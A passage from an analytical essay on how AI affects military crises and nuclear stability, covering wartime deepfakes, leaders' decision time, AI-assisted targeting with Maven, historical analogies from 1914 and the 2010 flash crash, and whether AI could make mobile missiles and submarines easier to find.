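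Bad data can do similar damage even when nobody has tampered with it. Agahi cites the American and Israeli war against Iran as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

### Fakes in the fighting of 2025 and 2026

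India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and forgeries spread on both sides. In one video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat found that someone had altered older footage of him, and that several Indian news outlets had reported the admission as real. Other false reports did not require AI. Indian television channels announced victories that had never happened, including the destruction of Karachi's port.

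No public evidence shows that any of these fakes changed a military decision. Pakistan's government and India's armed forces both knew whether India had attacked the Pakistani port. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May while false reports were still circulating. Some of the fakes did reach politicians. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper *Dawn* found that the front page he was apparently relying on was forged.

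That forgery only flattered its audience, but a forgery about something the government could not quickly check, such as a rival's secret order to prepare nuclear weapons, might have been far more dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much the false reports hardened public opinion, or how the two governments would have coped if the fighting had lasted for weeks.

Less is known about the effects of fakes in the 2026 war with Iran. AI Frontiers reports that the war included online disinformation campaigns, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them. It also says that deepfakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, but it does not link any deepfake to a military order. The false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the war came from a chatbot's mistake, not a forgery. It came much closer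 to causing an armed incident than any known fake from that war, perhaps because it reached commanders through an official channel.

### When true evidence looks fake

As people learn how easily anyone can forge a video, they may stop believing real ones. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend". A government filmed moving missiles can say the video is AI-generated. Its rival, having seen many fakes, may then ignore a warning it should have acted on.

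Claims of forgery were a problem long before AI. In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council genuine photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet ambassador called the evidence false. The year before, Stevenson had shown the UN misleading photographs of what appeared to be a Cuban defector's plane. The CIA had painted the plane as part of a cover story, which Stevenson believed.

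During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a Chinese newspaper reported that Pakistan had shot down Indian fighter jets, and India's embassy in Beijing accused it of spreading disinformation. Some of the pictures online did come from old crashes, which made it easier to dismiss a report that was partly true. At the end of the month, India's most senior military officer acknowledged that the country had lost aircraft but rejected Pakistan's claim of six.

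The best experimental evidence suggests that false claims of forgery only sometimes work. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults text or video reports of real political scandals, along with politicians' claims that the reports were misinformation. The claims won back some support when the report was text, but not when it was video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video became widely available, so such claims may now work better against video. They also tested how voters judge politicians, whereas an intelligence agency judging a rival state's denial would have other evidence to compare it with.

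Making fake-detection software stricter lets fewer fakes through but also rejects more genuine material. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 videos in a crisis, of which 800 are fake and 200 are genuine. A detector that rejects 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine videos would let through 80 fakes and discard 20 genuine videos. A stricter setting that rejected 99% of the fakes and 40% of the genuine videos would let through only 8 fakes but discard 80 genuine videos. The better setting depends on whether acting on a false report or missing a real attack would be worse.

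Some cameras can add a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered a recording since it was made. Signatures would help an honest government prove that its evidence is genuine, provided its rival trusts the camera and the people who hold the signing keys. They would not stop anyone from filming a staged scene, and a genuine recording from a phone without the feature might look more suspicious than it does now.

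## Less time to decide

It takes time to check a satellite warning against radar, ring back an unexpected caller or trace a report to its source. AI could change how much time leaders have in three ways. A state's own staff may work faster, which gives its leaders longer to think. But leaders may also hurry because they expect a rival to act faster, even if the rival is no faster than before. And machines on both sides may react to each other before any human can intervene.

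### A time budget for a nuclear warning

A leader who wants to retaliate before an attack lands can use only part of the missiles' flight time to decide:

decision time = flight time − detection − verification − briefing − transmission

Transmission here covers everything between the leader's order and the launch. Suppose that missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, and that the four steps take 3, 5, 4 and 6 minutes. The leader then has 30 − 3 − 5 − 4 − 6 = 12 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and verification from 8 minutes to 4, the leader has 16. But if the attack also arrives in 20 minutes instead of 30, the leader has only 6.

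| Illustrative minutes left to decide | Attack arrives in 30 minutes | Attack arrives in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and verification take 8 minutes | 12 | 2 |
| Detection and verification take 4 minutes | 16 | 6 |

If two rivals both speed up their warning systems and their attacks, the time each has to decide falls from 12 minutes to 6. Yet each still has a reason to speed up its warning system, because without faster warning, its rival's faster attacks would leave it only 2 minutes.

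AI is more likely to shorten the preparations for an attack than the flight of a missile. Preparations such as choosing targets and assigning weapons to them might otherwise have given the rival hours or days of warning. AI does not make a ballistic missile fly faster, so an attack that arrives in 20 minutes would have to come from a closer launcher or a different trajectory.

The real figures are close to those in the example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, gives a more detailed timeline in *The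 U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | Officers contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president on the threat and the options |
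| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars detect the missiles (minutes 10–15) |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The president has about seven minutes to deliberate, after a briefing of about one minute. AI could shorten the three minutes that early-warning teams spend assessing satellite data, but even an instant assessment would give the president only three more minutes. Officers would still need time to reach the president, and radars still could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon.

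If missiles fired from submarines arrived in 15 minutes, these procedures would leave no time to deliberate. The steps before deliberation take 10 minutes, and the steps between the order and the first launch take another 5. Blair also thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably go undetected until they hit.

The value of an extra minute depends on what the leader can learn in it. In the earlier example of an alarm during a crisis, a second sensor that detected nothing lowered the chance of a real attack from 91% to 9%. A president who had to decide by minute 10 would have only the satellite's warning, without the radar results that would be available by minute 15. Extra minutes spent reprocessing the same satellite data would help much less.

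### Maven and the pace of targeting

The best evidence that AI speeds up a state's own forces comes from conventional war. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Its software marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike each one. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, who founded the programme, as saying analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says one system now does work that used to require people to move information by hand between eight or nine systems.

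The army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the Department of War, the exercises began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise. C4ISRNET reported that, after several years of work, soldiers could pass along a target in under a minute. It also quoted a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which described the ultimate goal as helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour", or one every 3.6 seconds.

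Kahn and colleagues write that the corps made accurate targeting 100 times faster. The assessment that CSIS quotes supports a different claim, that the corps matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about a hundredth of the staff. Using fewer staff does not necessarily make targeting faster.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested the system on a much larger scale. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a similar White House count for the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. The overall average was about 340 targets a day. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that commanders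 received in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

AI's contribution to this pace is uncertain. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it calculated this. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, predicts that people will remember the war as the first large operation "really driven" by AI. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

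The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and bombs are available and how many targets planners listed before the war. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, notes that Israel claimed to have struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of its 2023 campaign in Gaza, or about 478 a day. That is faster than the American average in Iran. But in the first four days of the Iran war, American and Israeli forces together struck targets at more than twice Israel's average rate in Gaza. Israel also used AI to suggest targets in Gaza, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a large air force.

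There is even less evidence on errors. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike on the school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If the intelligence was out of date, software that processed it faster would have left less time for someone to notice. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing tasks.

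Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, finds no evidence that early versions of the Maven software reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Civilian harm rose, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year, so the increase may have had little to do with the software. Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid that killed the leader of Islamic State. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the commander called in an attack on it, although the detection did not show who was inside. Two men died, and a third, who lost an arm, said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account.

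There is little public evidence that the pace of strikes itself escalated the war with Iran. The pace also did not produce a quick victory. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, yet almost nine months later his son was leading the country and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Axios reported that by July the head of US Central Command had told his superiors that he had mostly run out of targets on his list. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

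### What railway timetables did in 1914

Writers who fear that speed will take decisions away from leaders often cite the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's armies relied on mobilisation, calling up reservists and carrying them to the frontier on trains that staff officers had planned years in advance. An army that finished first might attack before its enemy was ready, so generals counted every day of delay as a loss. On 31 July 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that each day it waited to call up reservists could mean giving up at least 15 kilometres of territory.

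Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia wanted to deter Austria without alarming Germany, so its leaders considered mobilising only the districts facing Austria. The generals objected that they had no proper plan for this and that improvising one would disrupt any later full mobilisation. Tsar Nicholas II approved full mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and approved it again the next day.

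Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. It planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day of Russian mobilisation left less time for this. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, so German mobilisation led almost at once to an invasion, whereas Russia could mobilise and keep its army behind the border. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising and declared war on 1 August.

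That afternoon a message from London seemed to suggest that France might stay neutral. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The staff had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern campaign in 1913.

A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest case for the railways' importance in *War by Timetable* (1969), arguing that the plans had trapped the statesmen who relied on them. Marc Trachtenberg disputes this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, arguing that leaders understood that mobilisation would probably mean war and chose it anyway. Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on German leaders who wanted war or were willing to risk it, while Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility among several governments. Moltke claimed that he could not send the army east, but Hermann von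 Staab, who had been in charge of Germany's military railways, later published a book arguing that most of it could have been sent there.

The events of that week also count against a strict version of Taylor's argument. The tsar stopped a mobilisation, if only for a day. On 30 July, France ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometres from the border to avoid an incident, although this put them at a military disadvantage. The timetables made waiting look risky and left Germany with one prepared plan, but its leaders had accepted that plan in peacetime.

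AI could make this problem worse or better. If armed forces expected a decisive advantage from striking a few hours before their rivals, leaders might face within hours the pressure that built over days in 1914. But planning software could have given Moltke a rough new railway timetable in an afternoon. A government can hold back more easily if its staff can quickly prepare a smaller or later operation. Someone still has to ask for these alternatives, and the forces must be able to carry them out.

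### The market crash of 6 May 2010

The usual example of machines acting faster than people can follow is the "flash crash" of the US stock market on 6 May 2010. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

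The firm had set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They do not usually hold large positions for long, so at about 2:41 pm their programs began selling too. This raised the trading volume, and the original selling program responded by selling faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier orders. As other buyers became scarce, the fast traders' programs increasingly traded with each other, which raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000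 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, partly because many trading firms' computers had stopped buying and selling when prices moved too sharply. Some shares sold for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices.

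The exchange disputed the regulators' emphasis on one large sale, objecting that the selling program accounted for only a small part of the day's trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. In either case, rules that each firm considered sensible for itself combined to produce a crash that no firm wanted.

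Armed forces could face a similar problem if, for example, one side's software moved missiles whenever it detected enemy radar activity, and the other side's software turned on more radars whenever it detected missiles moving. Cyber operations are most like trading, because attack and defence can both happen in fractions of a second. Ships, drones and missiles have to travel, which often gives people minutes or hours to intervene.

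A military conflict differs most from the crash in how it can be stopped. One exchange controlled all trading in the E-Mini, so it could pause every participant at once. No institution can pause two opposing armies, and a state that paused alone might fear that its rival would take advantage. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterward, but a missile strike cannot be undone. When trading firms withdrew from the market, prices fell further because fewer buyers remained, whereas fighting usually eases if one side stops firing. Engineers designing market safeguards also had data from millions of similar transactions a day, far more than armed forces will have about war between major powers.

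The five-second pause worked because the exchange had set it up in advance. People couldn't have noticed the problem, agreed on a response and carried it out in the few seconds before the pause began. A state can build comparable limits into its own software, such as a requirement that a person approve any new type of action, but it can't make its rival do the same.

### Launching on warning and delegating authority

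A leader who fears losing a war in its first hour has a reason to prepare to act before the war's outcome is clear, for example by planning to launch on warning. Suppose launching on a false alarm would cause harm F, and waiting during a real attack would cause extra harm W because enemy missiles would destroy weapons or communications before the leader could use them. Launching at once causes less expected harm than waiting only if the chance that the alarm is real is greater than F / (F + W).

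F is the harm from launching on a false alarm, and W is the added harm from waiting if the attack is real. If F is 100 and W is 10 (illustrative figures), the leader should launch only if the alarm has more than a 91% chance of being real. If W rises to 100, the threshold falls to 50%. Fear of rapid defeat raises W, so a leader might launch on weaker evidence even with as much time to decide as before. W is small if most of the leader's weapons would survive an attack.

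American planners felt this pressure long before AI. A 1968 history of the air force's nuclear command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), discussed the danger that missiles from Soviet submarines would stop American missiles from leaving their silos, and suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer". Officials in the Carter administration later objected that although a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, no policy should require it.

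SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) argues that AI can add to this pressure even if armed forces keep it out of their nuclear systems. AI may speed up a conventional war, leaving less time to work out whether an attack on satellites or command networks is aimed at conventional or nuclear forces, since many of these systems serve both. The danger is greatest for states ready to launch on warning, such as Russia and the United States. China and India would take longer to fire because they usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. However, the Pentagon says China is moving towards launch on warning. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles between them would take only minutes to arrive.

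Another possible response is to delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons in advance, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the introduction to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable. A leader who expects to die or lose contact with the armed forces can authorise commanders to use the weapons under certain conditions. President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders such authority in the 1950s, in case they could not reach him after an attack. Khamenei's death on the first day of the Iran war may give other leaders a new reason to consider it.

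Delegation, like the Soviet Perimeter system, can reduce the pressure on a leader to fire early. But it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. If ten commanders each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the conditions for firing had been met, the total risk would be about 1% a year. The real risk could be higher in a crisis, when damaged communications might mislead several commanders at once.

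### Ways to give leaders more time

Faster detection should give a leader more time to check a warning, but a state can also use that time to launch on warning. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, noted that sensors able to detect Soviet launches could give the United States time to fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. According to another collection from the National Security Archive, launching on warning began to be possible when new radars provided about 15 minutes' notice.

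A president is never forced to launch. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think advisers would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that being able to choose between a prompt and a delayed response strengthens deterrence. Others reply that the option to launch quickly is itself dangerous, because without it a president would have to wait for better information.

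Trinkunas and Lin blame much of the time pressure on keeping missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can target in advance. Blair's timeline supports this view. American submarines would begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads had already landed, so using them does not require a decision within the first 17 minutes. If the United States relied on submarines and bombers, it could wait to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. This would add far more decision time than cutting three minutes from satellite analysis, as long as the submarines remained hard to find and the president could still communicate with them.

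Congress ordered a study of ways to give presidents more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) recommends keeping the ability to launch promptly. Chambers and colleagues argue that an enemy might use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war if it expected Washington to be too shocked or too slow to respond, and that visible readiness makes this less likely. They based their judgement on interviews with 33 experts, a workshop and two exercises, and they describe many of their conclusions as subjective.

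The study also shows that the time available depends on the decision. A president may have only minutes to launch missiles before they are destroyed in their silos, but hours or days to respond to a nuclear strike on an ally. Chambers and colleagues recommend training the president's advisers, protecting weapons and communications, and detecting signs of an attack before any missile is launched. AI could help most with detecting these early signs, since several hours' notice would make a few minutes saved later almost irrelevant. But a false prediction of an attack could also start a crisis several hours earlier.

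Political decisions usually remain slow even when targeting is fast. In October 1962 Kennedy and his advisers spent about a week discussing the Soviet missiles in Cuba before he announced a naval blockade, and no targeting system would have made him act sooner. Many in the group had favoured air strikes at first. Kennedy said that December that they would probably have chosen less prudently if forced to act within the first 24 hours.

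Slow decisions by political leaders offer less protection when lower-ranking officers can cause an international incident. Suppose that 1% of strikes hit the wrong target. At the average pace of the American campaign in Iran, that would mean three or four mistaken strikes a day, and at a tenth of that pace, about one every three days. A government that needed a full day to investigate each mistake and explain it to an angry third country could keep up with the slower campaign but would fall further behind every day in the faster one.

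## Nuclear forces that become easier to find and destroy

A president can wait for proof of a nuclear attack only if enough weapons would survive it. States keep their nuclear weapons safe by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them and having many of them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making weapons harder to protect and hide. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. AI mainly makes weapons harder to hide, because software can search satellite images for missile launchers and underwater recordings for submarines.

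### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

If two rivals both have second-strike capability, neither can save itself by firing first. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) recounts the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that this made nuclear-armed states so cautious that the chance of a major war between them approached zero.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described what can happen when firing first does help. He imagined a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but the burglar may shoot because he expects the man to shoot, and the man may shoot because he realises this. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Between states, it can cause a pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike.

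Let a be a state's loss if it strikes first, including from any retaliation, and let b be its loss if the rival strikes first. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will strike. If the state loses nothing by waiting when the rival doesn't strike, the expected loss from waiting is qb. Striking first looks better when a is less than qb, or equivalently when q is greater than a/b.

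Suppose b is 100 and a is 80. Striking first would then make sense only if a leader were more than 80% sure that the rival was going to attack. If better tracking let the state destroy more of its rival's missiles, and so lowered a to 30, the threshold would fall to 30%. When the rival's ability to retaliate is secure, a stays close to b or above it, so even a leader who is nearly certain of an attack has no reason to fire first.

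Fear on one side can then increase fear on the other. Suppose each of two leaders will strike first if they think the risk of being attacked is above 30%. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is an aggressor who will attack regardless, which is not enough to make them strike. But each also thinks there is a 15% chance that the other is peaceful but so nervous that a 20% risk of attack would make them strike. The total risk is 35%, so both strike, although neither is an aggressor. If the threshold were 80%, the same suspicions would not cause a war.

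A tracking advantage on one side is enough to start this. If state A learns to find state B's missiles, A has less to lose by striking first. B has as much to lose by striking as before, but it now has reason to think an attack by A is more likely.

### Five steps from search to strike

Most nuclear-armed states with land-based missiles put some of them on mobile launchers, usually large vehicles that can leave their base and hide. To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to complete five steps.

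| Step | What AI can add | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches images of a whole region | The launcher is in a tunnel, or no satellite is overhead |
| Identify | Tells a launcher from an ordinary lorry | Decoys or camouflage fool the software |
| Track | Links sightings and predicts routes | The launcher moves during a gap in coverage |
| Pass on | Sends the position to a suitable weapon | The defender jams or destroys the communication links |
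| Strike | Guides the weapon late in its flight | The launcher drives away before the weapon arrives |

AI can help most with the first three. Satellites with synthetic-aperture radar can make images at night and through cloud. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining these images with ordinary photographs makes hiding much harder, because a launcher has to escape both kinds of sensor at once. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports researchers' view that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could plausibly keep almost constant watch over most areas where mobile missiles might go. Neither publication includes a test against a country trying to hide its launchers.

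If each of the five steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Flawless software for finding, identifying and tracking would raise that only to 96%, because the last two steps could still fail.

### The chance of destroying every launcher

An attacker who fears retaliation has to destroy all the launchers, or nearly all. If a state has 20 launchers and the outcomes are independent, a 90% chance of destroying each one gives only a 12% chance of destroying them all (0.9²⁰). If the chance for each is 99%, the chance of destroying them all is 82%.

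| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 20 if outcomes are independent | Chance if all 20 succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 90% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 99% |

Real outcomes would not be independent, because the whole attack would rely on the same satellite network, communication system and image-recognition program. The last column shows the extreme case, in which all the outcomes depend on one shared fault. For a given average success rate, shared faults make both complete success and complete failure more likely. If each launcher had an independent 90% chance of being destroyed, the chance that more than five of the 20 would survive is about 1%. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all 20 would survive.

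Shared errors also reduce the benefit of firing more weapons. Two warheads that each have an independent 90% chance of destroying a launcher have a 99% chance together. But if the first misses because the launcher is somewhere else, a second aimed at the same spot will miss too. Planners could not measure these errors well in peacetime, because a rival would save its best decoys and jammers for a war.

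Better tracking can greatly lower the threshold for a first strike. Suppose b is still 100, and the attacker loses 10 from the war itself and another 90 if there is any retaliation. If the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent, at least one launcher survives 88% of the time, so a is about 89. At 99%, at least one survives 18% of the time, and a is about 26. Raising the chance of destroying each launcher by nine percentage points therefore lowers the threshold from 89% to 26%.

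Some scholars reply that even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS. An 18% risk of losing a city is slightly worse than the odds in Russian roulette. No sane leader would accept that risk in peacetime, since the chance of an enemy attack on any given day is tiny. The reply is weaker in a crisis, if a leader has come to believe that an attack is likely anyway.

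A defender can also build more launchers. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all of them falls to 37% when there are 100. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because they would leave an attacker fewer targets while its sensors and conventional weapons improved. But building extra missiles for safety can set off a security dilemma.

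### Evidence on silos and mobile missiles

The figures are clearest for silos, which do not move. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary by Lieber and Press of their own research, estimates that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a reinforced silo rose from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% by 2017. The improvement came from better navigation and guidance, not from AI. Lieber and Press think a strike could now eliminate an arsenal of 200 silos. If the outcomes were independent, two warheads per silo would leave two silos intact on average. Three per silo, or 600 warheads, would give the attacker an 82% chance of destroying them all.

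Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, used a RAND model to study mobile launchers. They found that an attacker who knew a launcher's exact position could still miss it, because the launcher could drive away while the weapon was in flight. If the flight took ten minutes, the attacker would need three of the US Navy's 475-kiloton warheads, or five of its 100-kiloton ones, to cover the area a single launcher could have reached. One or two nuclear warheads could be enough if they were carried by accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby. Conventional weapons might be enough if they were only a few minutes' flight away.

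A weapon's flight time matters because the area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of that time. At 30 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 5 kilometres in ten minutes, which leaves the attacker up to 79 square kilometres to cover. Halving the time to five minutes reduces that to 20 square kilometres. AI could help a weapon correct its course, but Geist and Lohn conclude that the attacker would still need forces close to the launchers, and that its opportunities to strike would last only minutes.

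In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz adds that an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once and send all their positions to its weapons before any launcher moved. He thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that mobile missiles are much easier to find than most analysts believe. A Soviet SS-25 missile and its launcher weighed more than 100 tons and could use only certain roads. It travelled in a convoy with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the convoy's radio messages could reveal its location. After years of listening, an intelligence agency could learn where these convoys usually went. Since then, the United States has acquired stealthy drones that can circle over a country with weak air defences, and ground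 sensors small enough to disguise as rocks.

Long and Green think the Gulf War of 1991, which sceptics usually cite, is a misleading comparison. American-led forces flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed success, but nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, the attackers used slow aircraft with conventional bombs, and the Iraqis sent orders by landline or courier, which left little to intercept. A nuclear-armed state could also send orders that way, but it would then find it harder to order its crews to retaliate, or might have to let them fire without an order.

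The 2026 war with Iran gives a rough idea of what AI-assisted targeting can do against a country that hides its weapons. Iran kept attacking American forces and oil tankers despite thousands of American strikes. Its conventional weapons are cheaper and more numerous than nuclear missiles, so the war was not a test of counterforce. But the result is still discouraging for a planner who must destroy every launcher.

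Mobile launchers are also easy to find until a government sends them into hiding. The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, so tracking matters only after a government has raised its alert level. A government that fears an attack therefore has good reason to disperse its launchers early in a crisis. Its rival may read the dispersal as preparation for war, and may see the hours before it is complete as the last good chance to strike.

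### Decoys and fooled software

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. At one, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let states track and target their rivals' retaliatory forces. A second group, which included an expert on training AI models to produce convincing fakes, disagreed and argued that machine learning is inherently easy to fool. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make a program classify it as something else.

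Decoys increase the number of warheads an attacker needs, even if they fool its software only some of the time. An attacker that uses three warheads for each launcher needs 60 to attack 20 launchers. If the defender adds 80 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real launchers, the attacker needs 300. The defender can use AI too, for example to choose unpredictable routes or generate false radio traffic.

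Participants at another of the workshops suggested attacking the sensors and communication links instead of fooling the AI. The Cipher Brief notes that combined targeting systems depend heavily on data networks and satellites, which creates new weak points. But if those satellites also provide the rival's early warning, an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war.

Newer studies have added more arguments than measurements. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that there is too little evidence to judge empirically how AI affects strategic stability. Zatsepina concludes that AI is likely to be destabilising in present conditions, but describes her analysis as conceptual. Armed forces would keep the results of a successful tracking programme secret, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to what they can do.

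### Tracking submarines

Submarines are usually the safest place for nuclear weapons, but they have not always been safe. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The American navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones that used a layer of the deep ocean in which sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS showed roughly where a submarine was, and an American submarine or aircraft then found and followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. Lieber and Press write that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. According to Long and Green, American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970 alone.

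In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed submarines whose longer-range missiles could threaten the United States from "bastions", waters near the Soviet coast that were too shallow for long-range listening and that the Soviet navy could defend. The United States responded with ships that towed sensitive microphones and with portable listening networks. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt "very comfortable" about his ability to do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

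AI could revive parts of this advantage. Horowitz describes sensors placed in advance at narrow passages and software that decides where to search. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has collected ocean data to train programs that might track submarines better than people do.

The physical obstacles are greater at sea than on land. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone that finds a submarine has to surface or send a signal by sound, which takes 100 seconds to travel 150 kilometres through water. Horowitz points out that such drones also have little room for batteries and must be quiet enough to avoid detection.

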